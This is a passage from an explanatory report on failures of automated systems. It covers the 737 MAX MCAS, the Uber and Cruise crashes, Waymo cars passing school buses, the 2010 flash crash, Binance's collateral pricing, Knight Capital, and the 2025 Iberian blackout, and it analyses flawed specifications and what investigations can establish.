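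The crews of the two accident flights and the earlier Lion Air flight responded in three different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions. No crew began the runaway-stabiliser procedure at the first movement. Three crews are too few to estimate how often pilots would fail to respond as expected, but those assumptions had to hold nearly every time a sensor failed.

Boeing had also changed MCAS during development, extending it from high-speed manoeuvres to low speeds, where the stabiliser has less effect and has to move further. After deciding on this change in March 2016, Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard in the simulator and kept the same rating. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, questioned how well the companies and officials involved had communicated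 about the change. The panel's chairman said MCAS had gone from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one.

The same panel found that the FAA's rules for modified aircraft worked well for separate changes, but poorly for the changes' cumulative effects and their interactions with the crew. Its chairman warned more broadly that regulations cannot cover every situation in a complex system, so an aircraft can comply with all of them and still be unsafe. Regulations are also specifications and, like those in the other cases, can lack necessary constraints. MCAS is an awkward example of this, since Boeing added it to comply with a regulation.

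### The order to pilots and the redesign

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised runaway-stabiliser procedure if MCAS acted wrongly. It had concluded from the Lion Air flight before the crash that an average crew with no warning could diagnose and handle the problem. One crew's success was weak evidence for this, especially since the next crew had crashed with the same fault. The FAA also told Boeing to address the software, but the order itself left the specification unchanged and tried to make pilots respond as it assumed they would. The Ethiopian accident happened four months later.

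The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and published its approval of the redesign on 18 November 2020. Boeing made four main changes to the way the flight-control software moves the stabiliser:

- MCAS compares the two sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold, and using the trim switches no longer resets it.
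- It stops before the stabiliser reaches a position that the pilots could not counter with the column alone.
- The two flight-control computers monitor each other's stabiliser commands and shut down faulty ones.

The last change addressed a very unlikely computer fault that had played no part in either accident. Boeing and the FAA found it while reviewing the whole trim system. AECL, by contrast, had repaired the Therac-25 one suspected fault at a time. The FAA also newly required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure, so the safety case no longer assumed that pilots would react fast. The FAA still required new training, and Boeing added or revised eight procedures.

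One fault in the Boeing 737 MAX does look like an implementation error. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to warn the crew when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. The repair made the warning work on every aircraft, as Boeing had intended. It is less clear whether the warning would have helped crews who were already dealing with several others.

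Maintenance also contributed. Indonesia's investigators found that someone had miscalibrated a replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft during an earlier repair, and that nobody had noticed. The FAA's report covered only aircraft design and left airlines' maintenance and the effectiveness of their training to others. The FAA had also certified the aircraft it was reviewing, so the foreign authorities and the NTSB are useful checks on its account.

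### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any pedestrian crossing. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB published its report on the crash in 2019.

Uber's system was supposed to detect and classify objects, predict where they would go and plan a path that avoided them. It based its predictions on those classifications. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would probably continue along the lane, and a pedestrian near a crossing might cross. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians who crossed elsewhere.

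The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, which would have been early enough to brake. The software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Those positions would have shown her moving steadily across the road. Without them, the software sometimes treated her as stationary and sometimes as travelling along the next lane.

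The software did not predict that Herzberg would be directly in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because the system produced false alarms and the company did not want the car to brake hard unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. By the time it ended, braking could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had programmed the car to issue an alert and slow gradually in that situation, rather than brake fully to make the impact less severe. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles an hour.

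The operator did not take over in time because she had been looking at her phone. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. This left the operator as the main protection during the one-second delay, as the pilots were when MCAS activated wrongly. Both designs depended on a person noticing a rare event and acting at once. Boeing had at least tested this assumption on pilots in a simulator, though incompletely. The NTSB criticised Uber for assessing safety risks inadequately and for having no proper means of keeping operators attentive during long, uneventful drives.

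As far as the NTSB's account shows, the software worked as designed. The design relied on false assumptions about where people cross and about the operator, and discarding the tracking history made the mistake about crossing worse. The ban on hard braking had a reasonable purpose, since unnecessary emergency stops can cause collisions, but it had no exception for an object that really was in the way.

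Uber later removed the one-second delay and modified the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. The company also left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second employee in each test car. When Uber ran the new software on the data from the crash, the software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian and began to brake about four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is good evidence that the detection and prediction problems mattered. But Uber ran the test itself, on an accident its engineers had already studied in detail, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar case.

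### Cruise's pull-over in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard but hit the woman and stopped with her trapped underneath. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet before it stopped. She survived with serious injuries.

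Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after many types of collision, so as not to obstruct traffic, and to remain where it was after others. The choice depended on features such as the place of impact and whether other road users were involved. According to the recall report that Cruise filed in November 2023, the software classed this collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over, which was the response Cruise had programmed for that classification.

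The engineering firm Exponent examined the accident for Cruise. It found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's side cameras after the impact, but the software did not recognise them as part of a person or track her under the car.

Whether the wrong classification was an implementation error depends on what counts as part of the machine. If the machine includes the software that interprets the sensors, and Cruise had specified that this software should recognise a frontal collision with a pedestrian, then the machine failed to meet its specification. If the machine is only the part that chooses a response, it followed its rules using false information. Either way, the rule for pulling over lacked a constraint. A human driver who had just hit a pedestrian would usually get out and look, but the rule allowed the car to move again after hitting something without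 confirmation that nobody was underneath it.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them stationary after a collision of this kind. The change did not address the earlier decision to brake for the woman, and the recall is not evidence that the same fault caused the initial collision.

The car recorded what happened, but Cruise controlled the recordings, and officials were slow to get the full sequence of events from the company. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over them.

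### Waymo and stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry after media reports that one of Waymo's driverless taxis had driven around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The incident happened in Atlanta, and the car passed close to where students were getting off (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

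Waymo gave its own explanation in December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the manufacturer fills in. It had designed its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. It also intended them to stay stopped for a school bus with its signals on. In August it released new software that predicted other road users' actions differently, and most of its cars were using the software by mid-September. According to Waymo, some cars then stopped or slowed for a school bus but drove on because the software wrongly classified them as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle.

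The first case that Waymo later attributed to this behaviour occurred on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In the new software, avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a bus. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and reported no collisions.

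If Waymo is right about these early incidents, they resemble the Cruise accident in that an instruction to get out of the way applied when the car should have stayed put. But this is the company's account, and neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has made that finding.

KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had told NHTSA of 19 incidents since the start of the school year. In one, the district said, a student had just passed in front of the Waymo car and was still crossing the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo refused, a district spokesman told CBS News, and by 1 December the company had received a 20th citation, after the date on which it said it had completed the fix.

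Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the updates had brought performance around school buses to "a level better than human drivers". He also said Waymo's cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That may well be true, but the crash rate doesn't measure how often the cars illegally pass stopped school buses, which a car can do repeatedly without hitting anyone.

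The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a later incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo car contacted remote assistance, a service in which a person at a distance gives a driverless car information or advice. Its prompt asked whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth vehicle passed. The remote assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and there was no crash.

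The sequence of events suggests an assumption that the remote assistant's answer would be correct. It does not show why the assistant gave that answer, what they could see, or why the software needed human input. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause for this incident or the others in Austin, including a second one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

In November 2026, NHTSA said that it had opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the intended problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. NHTSA said that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo completed the update. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements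 can be true, since the later incidents could all have occurred between mid-November and March. A lack of citations since then would be encouraging, but violations lead to citations only if somebody sees them and issues one.

Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that the agency also wants to identify what led to the incidents after the update. The agency has not announced an answer. The old behaviour may have persisted in some situations, or the later incidents may have had other causes, as the different sequence in January might suggest. It is therefore too early to attribute them to a failed repair like the Therac-25's.

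None of the reports on these school-bus incidents mentions a collision. In January 2026, a Waymo car did hit a child, who had minor injuries, near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA (2026) opened a separate inquiry into whether that car had been cautious enough around a school at drop-off time.

### What investigations can establish

Official investigators are good at working out the sequence of events. The flight recorders show that MCAS moved the stabiliser about five seconds after a pilot stopped trimming, and Uber's data show, to a tenth of a second, when the software reclassified an object. Witnesses could not have supplied these timings. Without the recorders, the Lion Air crew's struggle might have looked like a single long dive.

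Investigators can also find out what designers intended. The NTSB read parts of Boeing's safety analysis, and Boeing explained the assumptions behind it. The evidence from Waymo is weaker because its recall report describes the design in a few paragraphs that the company wrote itself.

Frequency is much harder to establish. An investigation usually begins because something has gone wrong, and investigators seldom know how often the same software met the same situation without harm, or with harm that nobody reported. When NHTSA opened its school-bus inquiry, it considered it likely that similar incidents had already happened. This was a reasonable inference from the roughly two million miles Waymo's cars were driving each week, but not a count. The existing counts also differ. Waymo's 12 citations were those it linked to one behaviour up to mid-November, while the Austin district's 19 or 20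 included every illegal pass it knew of. The bus in the January incident had cameras that photograph passing vehicles, and a district without them would presumably find fewer violations.

A useful failure rate requires counting the opportunities for failure as well as the failures. For school buses, that would mean counting how often Waymo's cars, and human drivers on similar roads, encountered one with its signals on. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in the January incident were not Waymo's, which shows why the comparison matters. But the incident cannot be used to compare the rates, since the NTSB investigated it because a Waymo car was involved. Cruise estimated that its fault might lead to a serious collision once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, a tenfold range that conveys the uncertainty better than a single figure would.

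An investigation usually cannot measure how much each cause contributed. The Lion Air accident required a miscalibrated sensor, software that acted on its readings and a crew that did not cut out the motor. The closest comparison is the aircraft's previous flight, which had the same sensor fault but a different crew. It landed safely, which shows that the software's behaviour did not make a crash inevitable. This does not establish that the second crew was the main cause of the accident, because neither crew would have faced the danger if the software had compared the aircraft's two sensors.

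Statements of probable cause do not settle what caused an accident either. In Tempe, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's safety management among the contributing factors. That ranking is a judgement about responsibility and prevention, and one could accept every fact in the report and rank the causes differently. Volvo simulated the same crash with its own emergency braking switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations. This test comes closer to isolating a cause because it changes only one thing, but its result depends on how well the simulation represents the pedestrian and the car.

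Repairs seldom offer such a clean test. Boeing changed the sensor logic, the number of activations, the limit on movement, the alerts and the procedures together, while the FAA required new training. Waymo's recall report mentions "other enhancements" around school buses in the same update. Companies have good reason to fix everything they can at once when lives are at risk, but if the accidents then stop, investigators cannot tell from the safer record which changes stopped them.

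## Market crashes and a power failure reconstructed from records

In a market crash or a blackout, hundreds of machines with different owners act on one another within seconds, so investigators have to assemble the records of many companies. In the aircraft and car accidents, a single machine did most of the harm, and it usually carried a recorder. The time stamps on orders, trades and voltage readings show what happened first, which is often enough to rule out a suspected cause. Most disagreements about market crashes and blackouts are about what would have happened if one machine had followed a different rule.

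### The selling program of 6 May 2010

In the flash crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down over 4% from the previous day's close fell another 5 or 6% in a few minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated it together and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010). The commissions themselves expressed no view on the report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary that gives the sequence minute by minute.

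The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. An investor who owns many shares can sell E-Minis as a hedge, because if the market falls, the gain on the contracts offsets the loss on the shares. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its holdings. The staffs did not name the company, but many people identified it as Waddell & Reed, which had said in May that it did not intentionally disrupt the markets.

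The program was set to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". It finished in about 20 minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of a large order, using a mix of manual trades and programs that also took account of price and time.

The rule uses volume as a proxy for liquidity, the market's capacity to absorb orders without a large change in price. A large order usually moves the price less when many people are trading, and 9% of volume sounds modest. But the rule works only if more buyers are willing to keep contracts when more contracts change hands. By 2:30 p.m. that day, the orders waiting to buy E-Minis had fallen to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion early in the morning, although trading was heavy.

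High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very often and avoid holding much at any time, were probably among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, about a third of the volume. As volume rose, the program sold faster, although longer-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold.

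An illustration with invented numbers shows how such a rule can respond to its own effects. Let S be the number of contracts the program sells in a minute, B the volume from everybody else's unrelated trades, and k the number of times that traders resell each of the program's contracts within the minute. Each contract counts once when the program sells it and k more times when others pass it on, so the total volume is B + (1 + k)S. The program's sales in the next minute are then

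S(next) = 0.09 × (B + (1 + k)S)

If B is 10,000 contracts a minute and the program starts from nothing, its sales per minute develop like this:

| Minute | No resales (k = 0) | Five resales (k = 5) | Eleven resales (k = 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,056 |
| Eventually | 989 | 1,957 | No limit |

Sales stop changing when S(next) equals S, which gives S = 0.09B / (1 − 0.09(1 + k)). That is 0.099B with no resales and 0.196B with five, so reselling each contract five times about doubles the program's rate of selling without any new buyers. Once k exceeds about 10.1, each contract sold in one minute leads to the sale of more than one in the next, and sales grow until the program has no contracts left to sell.

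The formula leaves out prices, and nobody knows what k was on 6 May, but there is good evidence that much of the volume was of this kind. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings, which the staffs called a "hot-potato" effect. These figures are not enough to calculate k, because some of the contracts came from other sellers.

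The E-Mini fell about 3% in the four minutes before 2:45, then another 1.7% in about 15 seconds. The orders waiting to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-Mini trades, paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

The selling program was missing a constraint, such as a lowest acceptable price or a minimum duration, that would have slowed it down. It also relied on a false assumption about volume. The fund company wanted a hedge and got one within 20 minutes, though perhaps at a worse price than it had hoped for. Judged only by what its user wanted, the program might not count as a failure. But other investors and the regulators did not want prices to collapse for no good reason, and nothing in the program's instructions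 served to prevent that.

### How much of the crash the seller caused

The report appeared on 1 October 2010, and readers disagreed that day about whether the crash had a single cause. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit" and pointed to the bad news from Europe, the lack of buyers and the links between markets. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010) gave the cause in a subheading as "One big, bad trade".

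Both readings fit the staffs' figures. Between 2:32 and 2:45 the program sold about 35,000 contracts. All the "fundamental" sellers, those who wanted a lasting change in their holdings, sold over 80,000 net, while the fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. The program therefore accounted for less than half of the fundamental selling, but without its sales, and with nothing else changed, fundamental buying would have slightly exceeded selling. However, many traders were reacting to the falling price, so their trades would have changed too.

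The program sold the order's remaining 40,000 contracts between 2:45 and about 2:51, while prices were rising quickly. It sold more than 6,000 a minute in that period, compared with fewer than 3,000 a minute before the pause. Because prices rose even as the program sold more than twice as fast, it could not have set the direction of the market by itself, and its effect depended on how many buyers there were.

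CME made a similar point in its reply to the report, calling the order a legitimate hedge. It said that the order was 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running, and that more than half of it went through as the market rose. CME had an interest in defending its own market. The sales during the recovery are better evidence than the two volume figures. The share of the whole day's volume is weak evidence about a fall that took a few minutes. A share below 9% is what the rule was meant to produce, and it would be just as low if the program's own contracts were inflating the volume.

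Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used the CFTC's records of individual E-Mini trades to compare 6 May with the three days before it. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. These traders held contracts briefly and passed them on, as they did every day, which was of little use to a market that needed somebody to keep the contracts. If so, the crash cannot be explained by the traders' programs malfunctioning or their owners panicking.

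Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, put more weight on the link between futures and shares. Arbitrageurs normally buy E-Minis when they are cheap compared with the underlying shares while selling the shares, which spreads the pressure of a large sale over many more buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen found evidence that this activity broke down during the crash, so the seller was left with the few buyers in the E-Mini itself. However, arbitrage firms told the regulators' staffs in interviews that they were still buying E-Minis and selling shares at 2:45. The two accounts may be compatible if some firms continued and others stopped, but where they conflict, the trading records deserve more trust than the firms' recollections.

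In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. He had kept large sell orders in the E-Mini market on the day of the crash, and the CFTC alleged that they contributed to the imbalance between sellers and buyers. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, but the plea did not establish that he had caused the crash. He had used similar methods on many days when no crash followed, and by the authorities' account he had switched his program off shortly before the steepest part of the fall. The staffs' 2010 report does not mention him.

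The selling program probably set off the fall in a market that had already lost many of its buyers, and it probably would have done much less damage on an ordinary day. Nobody can say what percentage of the fall it caused, because that would require rerunning the afternoon with a different program, which is possible only with simulated trading agents.

### Pauses, stop-loss orders and penny quotes

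The trouble in individual shares started at about 2:45, just as the E-Mini was recovering, and no single large order caused it. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause if prices moved beyond a set threshold, so that people could check whether the prices were real or a data error. When the fall in the E-Mini spread to shares, many of these systems paused at about the same time. Some firms then offered less attractive prices or traded only a few shares by hand, and a significant number withdrew completely.

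Sell orders kept arriving, many of them stop-loss orders from private investors, which instruct a broker to sell once the price falls to a certain level. With few buyers left, each sale pushed the price lower and could trigger more stop-loss orders.

On 6 May some of these orders were matched with stub quotes, which are prices that a firm posts without expecting anyone to accept them, because no other quotes were available. Market makers, the firms that undertake to offer prices in a share at all times, had to quote both a buying and a selling price. A firm that no longer wanted to trade could comply by offering to buy at a penny or sell at $100,000. In the 20 minutes from 2:40, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices, and the exchanges cancelled them afterwards. But more than 98% of the shares traded in that period changed hands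 within 10% of the 2:40 price.

Stub quotes are the closest thing to specification gaming in the flash crash because they meet the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose. The rule existed so that investors could always trade, but a firm could satisfy it by quoting a price that no reasonable investor would accept. However, this tactic was chosen by people rather than discovered by a program through search.

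The pauses, by contrast, each worked as their owners intended and served a sensible purpose. A firm that stops trading for a minute does little harm if others keep trading. That is an awkward domain assumption because it concerns how everyone else's systems behave. If most firms set similar thresholds, the assumption holds on quiet days but fails for all of them at once. An engineer who tested any one of the systems alone would have found nothing wrong.

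CME's five-second stop was also an automatic pause, and it seems to have helped. It applied to every participant in the E-Mini at once, so orders could build up on both sides before trading resumed. The Economist noted that the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading briefly while other exchanges kept going, which sent orders to places less able to handle them. Circuit breakers that halt trading across the whole market already existed, but the fall was not large enough to trigger them. The SEC responded with a market-wide constraint that no single firm could have imposed. It began a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares, which stop trading in a share everywhere for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes.

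### Collateral at Binance in October 2025

A program can also start a wave of selling by valuing an asset incorrectly. On 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency prices fell sharply, and exchanges closed many positions that traders had financed with borrowed money. Armani (2025), in *Dune Digest 032*, put the total closed across the market at over $19 billion. A trader who borrows from an exchange must leave assets with it as collateral. If the collateral falls too far in value relative to the debt, a program sells the trader's position, which is known as liquidation.

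Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, accepted three tokens as collateral: USDe, WBETH and BNSOL. USDe is meant to be worth one dollar. WBETH and BNSOL represent holdings of two cryptocurrencies, ether and solana, that their owners have locked up to earn a return. According to The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*, Binance valued these tokens at their current prices on its own exchange and did not refer to other exchanges with more trading. Binance thus used its own prices as a proxy for what the collateral was worth.

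The proxy failed on 10 October, when USDe fell to $0.65 on Binance while its price on Curve, another trading platform, barely moved. The trading-software company 1Token reports in *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility* that WBETH fell to a low of about $431, compared with $3,435 for ether, and BNSOL to about $35, compared with $169 for solana. If these lows came at about the same time, WBETH was trading at roughly an eighth of the price of the coin behind it, and BNSOL at roughly a fifth.

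A hypothetical trader has deposited 100,000 USDe and owes $80,000. At $1 each, the tokens comfortably cover the debt. If the exchange's price falls to $0.65, the exchange values them at $65,000 and liquidates the position, even though the trader could still sell them for close to $100,000 on Curve. If the exchange then sells the tokens on its own market, it lowers the price it uses to value other traders' USDe. The fund company's program in 2010 had a similar weakness because its own sales affected the number it was following.

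The price proxy did cause forced sales, as Binance has conceded. In its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures*, the company offered compensation to customers who had used the three tokens as collateral and lost positions because the tokens' prices fell. It paid $283 million, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025).

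Binance denies that this caused the wider crash. It says the market reached its lowest point between 21:20 and 21:21 UTC, and the severe falls in the three tokens came after 21:36. If these times are right, those falls cannot have caused the market's low 15 minutes earlier. But the times come from Binance's own records, and Binance had an obvious reason to publish them. Its claim also covers only severe falls, so there may have been smaller discrepancies before 21:36, which could have led to some liquidations during the main fall.

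The Defiant quotes a different account from Haseeb Qureshi, a managing partner at the investment firm Dragonfly. He blamed Binance for the fall in USDe and said its oracle, the source of prices for its liquidation program, was poorly implemented. His account conflicts with Binance's less than it seems to, because a bad valuation rule could have liquidated customers' positions at 21:40 without having caused the market's low at 21:20.

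The $283 million is about 1.5% of the $19 billion, but this ratio does not show the valuation rule's share of the liquidations, because the two figures measure different things. CoinGape's *Binance to Compensate Users After Ethena's USDe Depeg During Crypto Market Crash* explains that Binance paid the difference between a customer's liquidation price and the market price at midnight, and automatically covered only the 40 minutes from 21:36 to 22:16. The $19 billion is the full size of the positions that exchanges closed. According to Armani, USDe was also below its intended price for about 90 minutes, longer than the compensation window.

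After the crash, Binance added the tokens' redemption prices (what holders can get by returning them to the issuer) to the index it uses for valuation. It also set a minimum price for USDe in the index. A few days before the crash, it had announced that it would value WBETH and BNSOL by what they represented, so it seems to have known about the weakness but not fixed it in time. If USDe ever loses the assets behind it, the minimum price will cause the exchange to overvalue it and liquidate too late.

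### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost over $460 million after 45 minutes of unwanted trading on 1 August 2012. As with the selling program of 2010, an automated system flooded the market with orders, but the cause was quite different. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the cause in detail. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

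Knight's router was a program that divided customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent them to the exchanges. It contained a function named Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter made Power Peg stop sending child orders once they had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

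In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated Power Peg, an old function they intended to delete. Over several days, a technician installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

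When the new service opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving 397 million shares. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers. The old code was still on them, so they began sending excess orders too.

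Knight's failure was chiefly an implementation error. Knight was right to want the router to stop when an order was filled, and the seven servers with the right code did so. Few accidents allow such a clean comparison, because all eight servers handled the same kind of orders that morning and differed only in what the technician had installed. Moving the counter without a test was an earlier implementation error. Copying the code properly would have prevented the trades, whereas the fund company's selling program would have made the same sales however carefully it was copied to another server.

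Knight's system also lacked a constraint, which was the reason for the SEC's case. Since July 2011 an SEC rule had required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders and against orders that would exceed a set amount of the firm's capital. Knight had nothing that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but no program enforced the limit. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of others. Staff had to notice the problem themselves, using a monitoring tool that did not show the limits.

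Such controls would have left Knight's coding fault in place but reduced the harm, roughly as the Therac-20's protective circuits did for its patients. An internal system also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", starting at about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

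The SEC also criticised how Knight had dealt with an earlier incident. In October 2011 one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices on a live market, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons, much the same mistake AECL had made with the Therac-25.

### Why the voltage rose in Spain

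At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout began with excessive voltage, the first of its kind in Europe according to ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Power cuts on this scale usually begin with too little generation or an overloaded line. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) presents the findings of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, led by engineers from Austria and Hungary.

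The panel's explanation relies on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth between the lines and the equipment without doing useful work. Engineers measure it in megavars (Mvar) and measure active power, which does the useful work, in megawatts (MW). Equipment lowers the nearby voltage when it absorbs reactive power and raises it when it supplies reactive power. Long high-voltage lines supply reactive power when they carry little current, which tends to raise the voltage.

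A power station can help control voltage by absorbing more reactive power when the voltage is high and less when it is low. Most renewable plants in Spain instead ran at a fixed power factor, which means they kept reactive power in a constant ratio to active power, whatever the voltage was. Suppose a group of solar plants absorbs 20 Mvar for every 100 MW it generates (an invented ratio). If its output falls by 500 MW, it absorbs 100 Mvar less, and the voltage rises. The plants do nothing to counter the rise, because their rule does not depend on voltage.

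That is close to what happened, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence from the panel's full report:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Two episodes of oscillation in the grid. Operators damp them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raises the voltage |
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power. The voltage rises |
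| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
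| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

Protective devices caused the disconnections. Each device cuts off its own plant when the voltage could damage it, but a disconnected plant also stops absorbing reactive power, and the lines that carried its output become more lightly loaded. Both effects raise the voltage at the remaining plants, so the next device operates. Similarly, when firms' trading systems paused in 2010, leaving the market was safe for each firm as long as the others stayed.

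Spain's rules also left very little room between the voltages allowed in normal operation and those at which generators could disconnect. The main 400-kilovolt (kV) grid was allowed to reach 435 kV at times, whereas Portugal's upper limit was 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service, so the grid could reach the disconnection threshold for some generators while still within its permitted range.

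Other means of lowering the voltage were slow or weak. Shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, could have helped, but at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity in Spain was connected. Operators had disconnected some of them when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and had to reconnect them manually. Several conventional power stations, which did have to regulate voltage, followed their targets less often than the rules required, though the panel acknowledged that some may have been exempt. The rules did not say how quickly these stations had to respond, and there was no penalty for ignoring a target.

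### Fixed ratios and early disconnections

Only part of this departed from instructions, because the fixed power factor was the official rule. The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, states that renewable plants operated in power factor control under Spanish regulations. In a presentation a few weeks after the blackout, EPRI (2025) had reported that these plants had long been required to be able to control voltage, but that the grid operator was not using this ability and planned to start only at the end of 2025.

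A solar plant that held its ratio perfectly on 28 April met its specification and helped to raise the voltage. The specification set the wrong goal, a ratio instead of a voltage, and the panel recommends changing to a voltage target wherever possible. A fixed ratio does less harm when output changes slowly and other stations control the voltage, and it may have seemed adequate when renewable plants were a small part of the supply.

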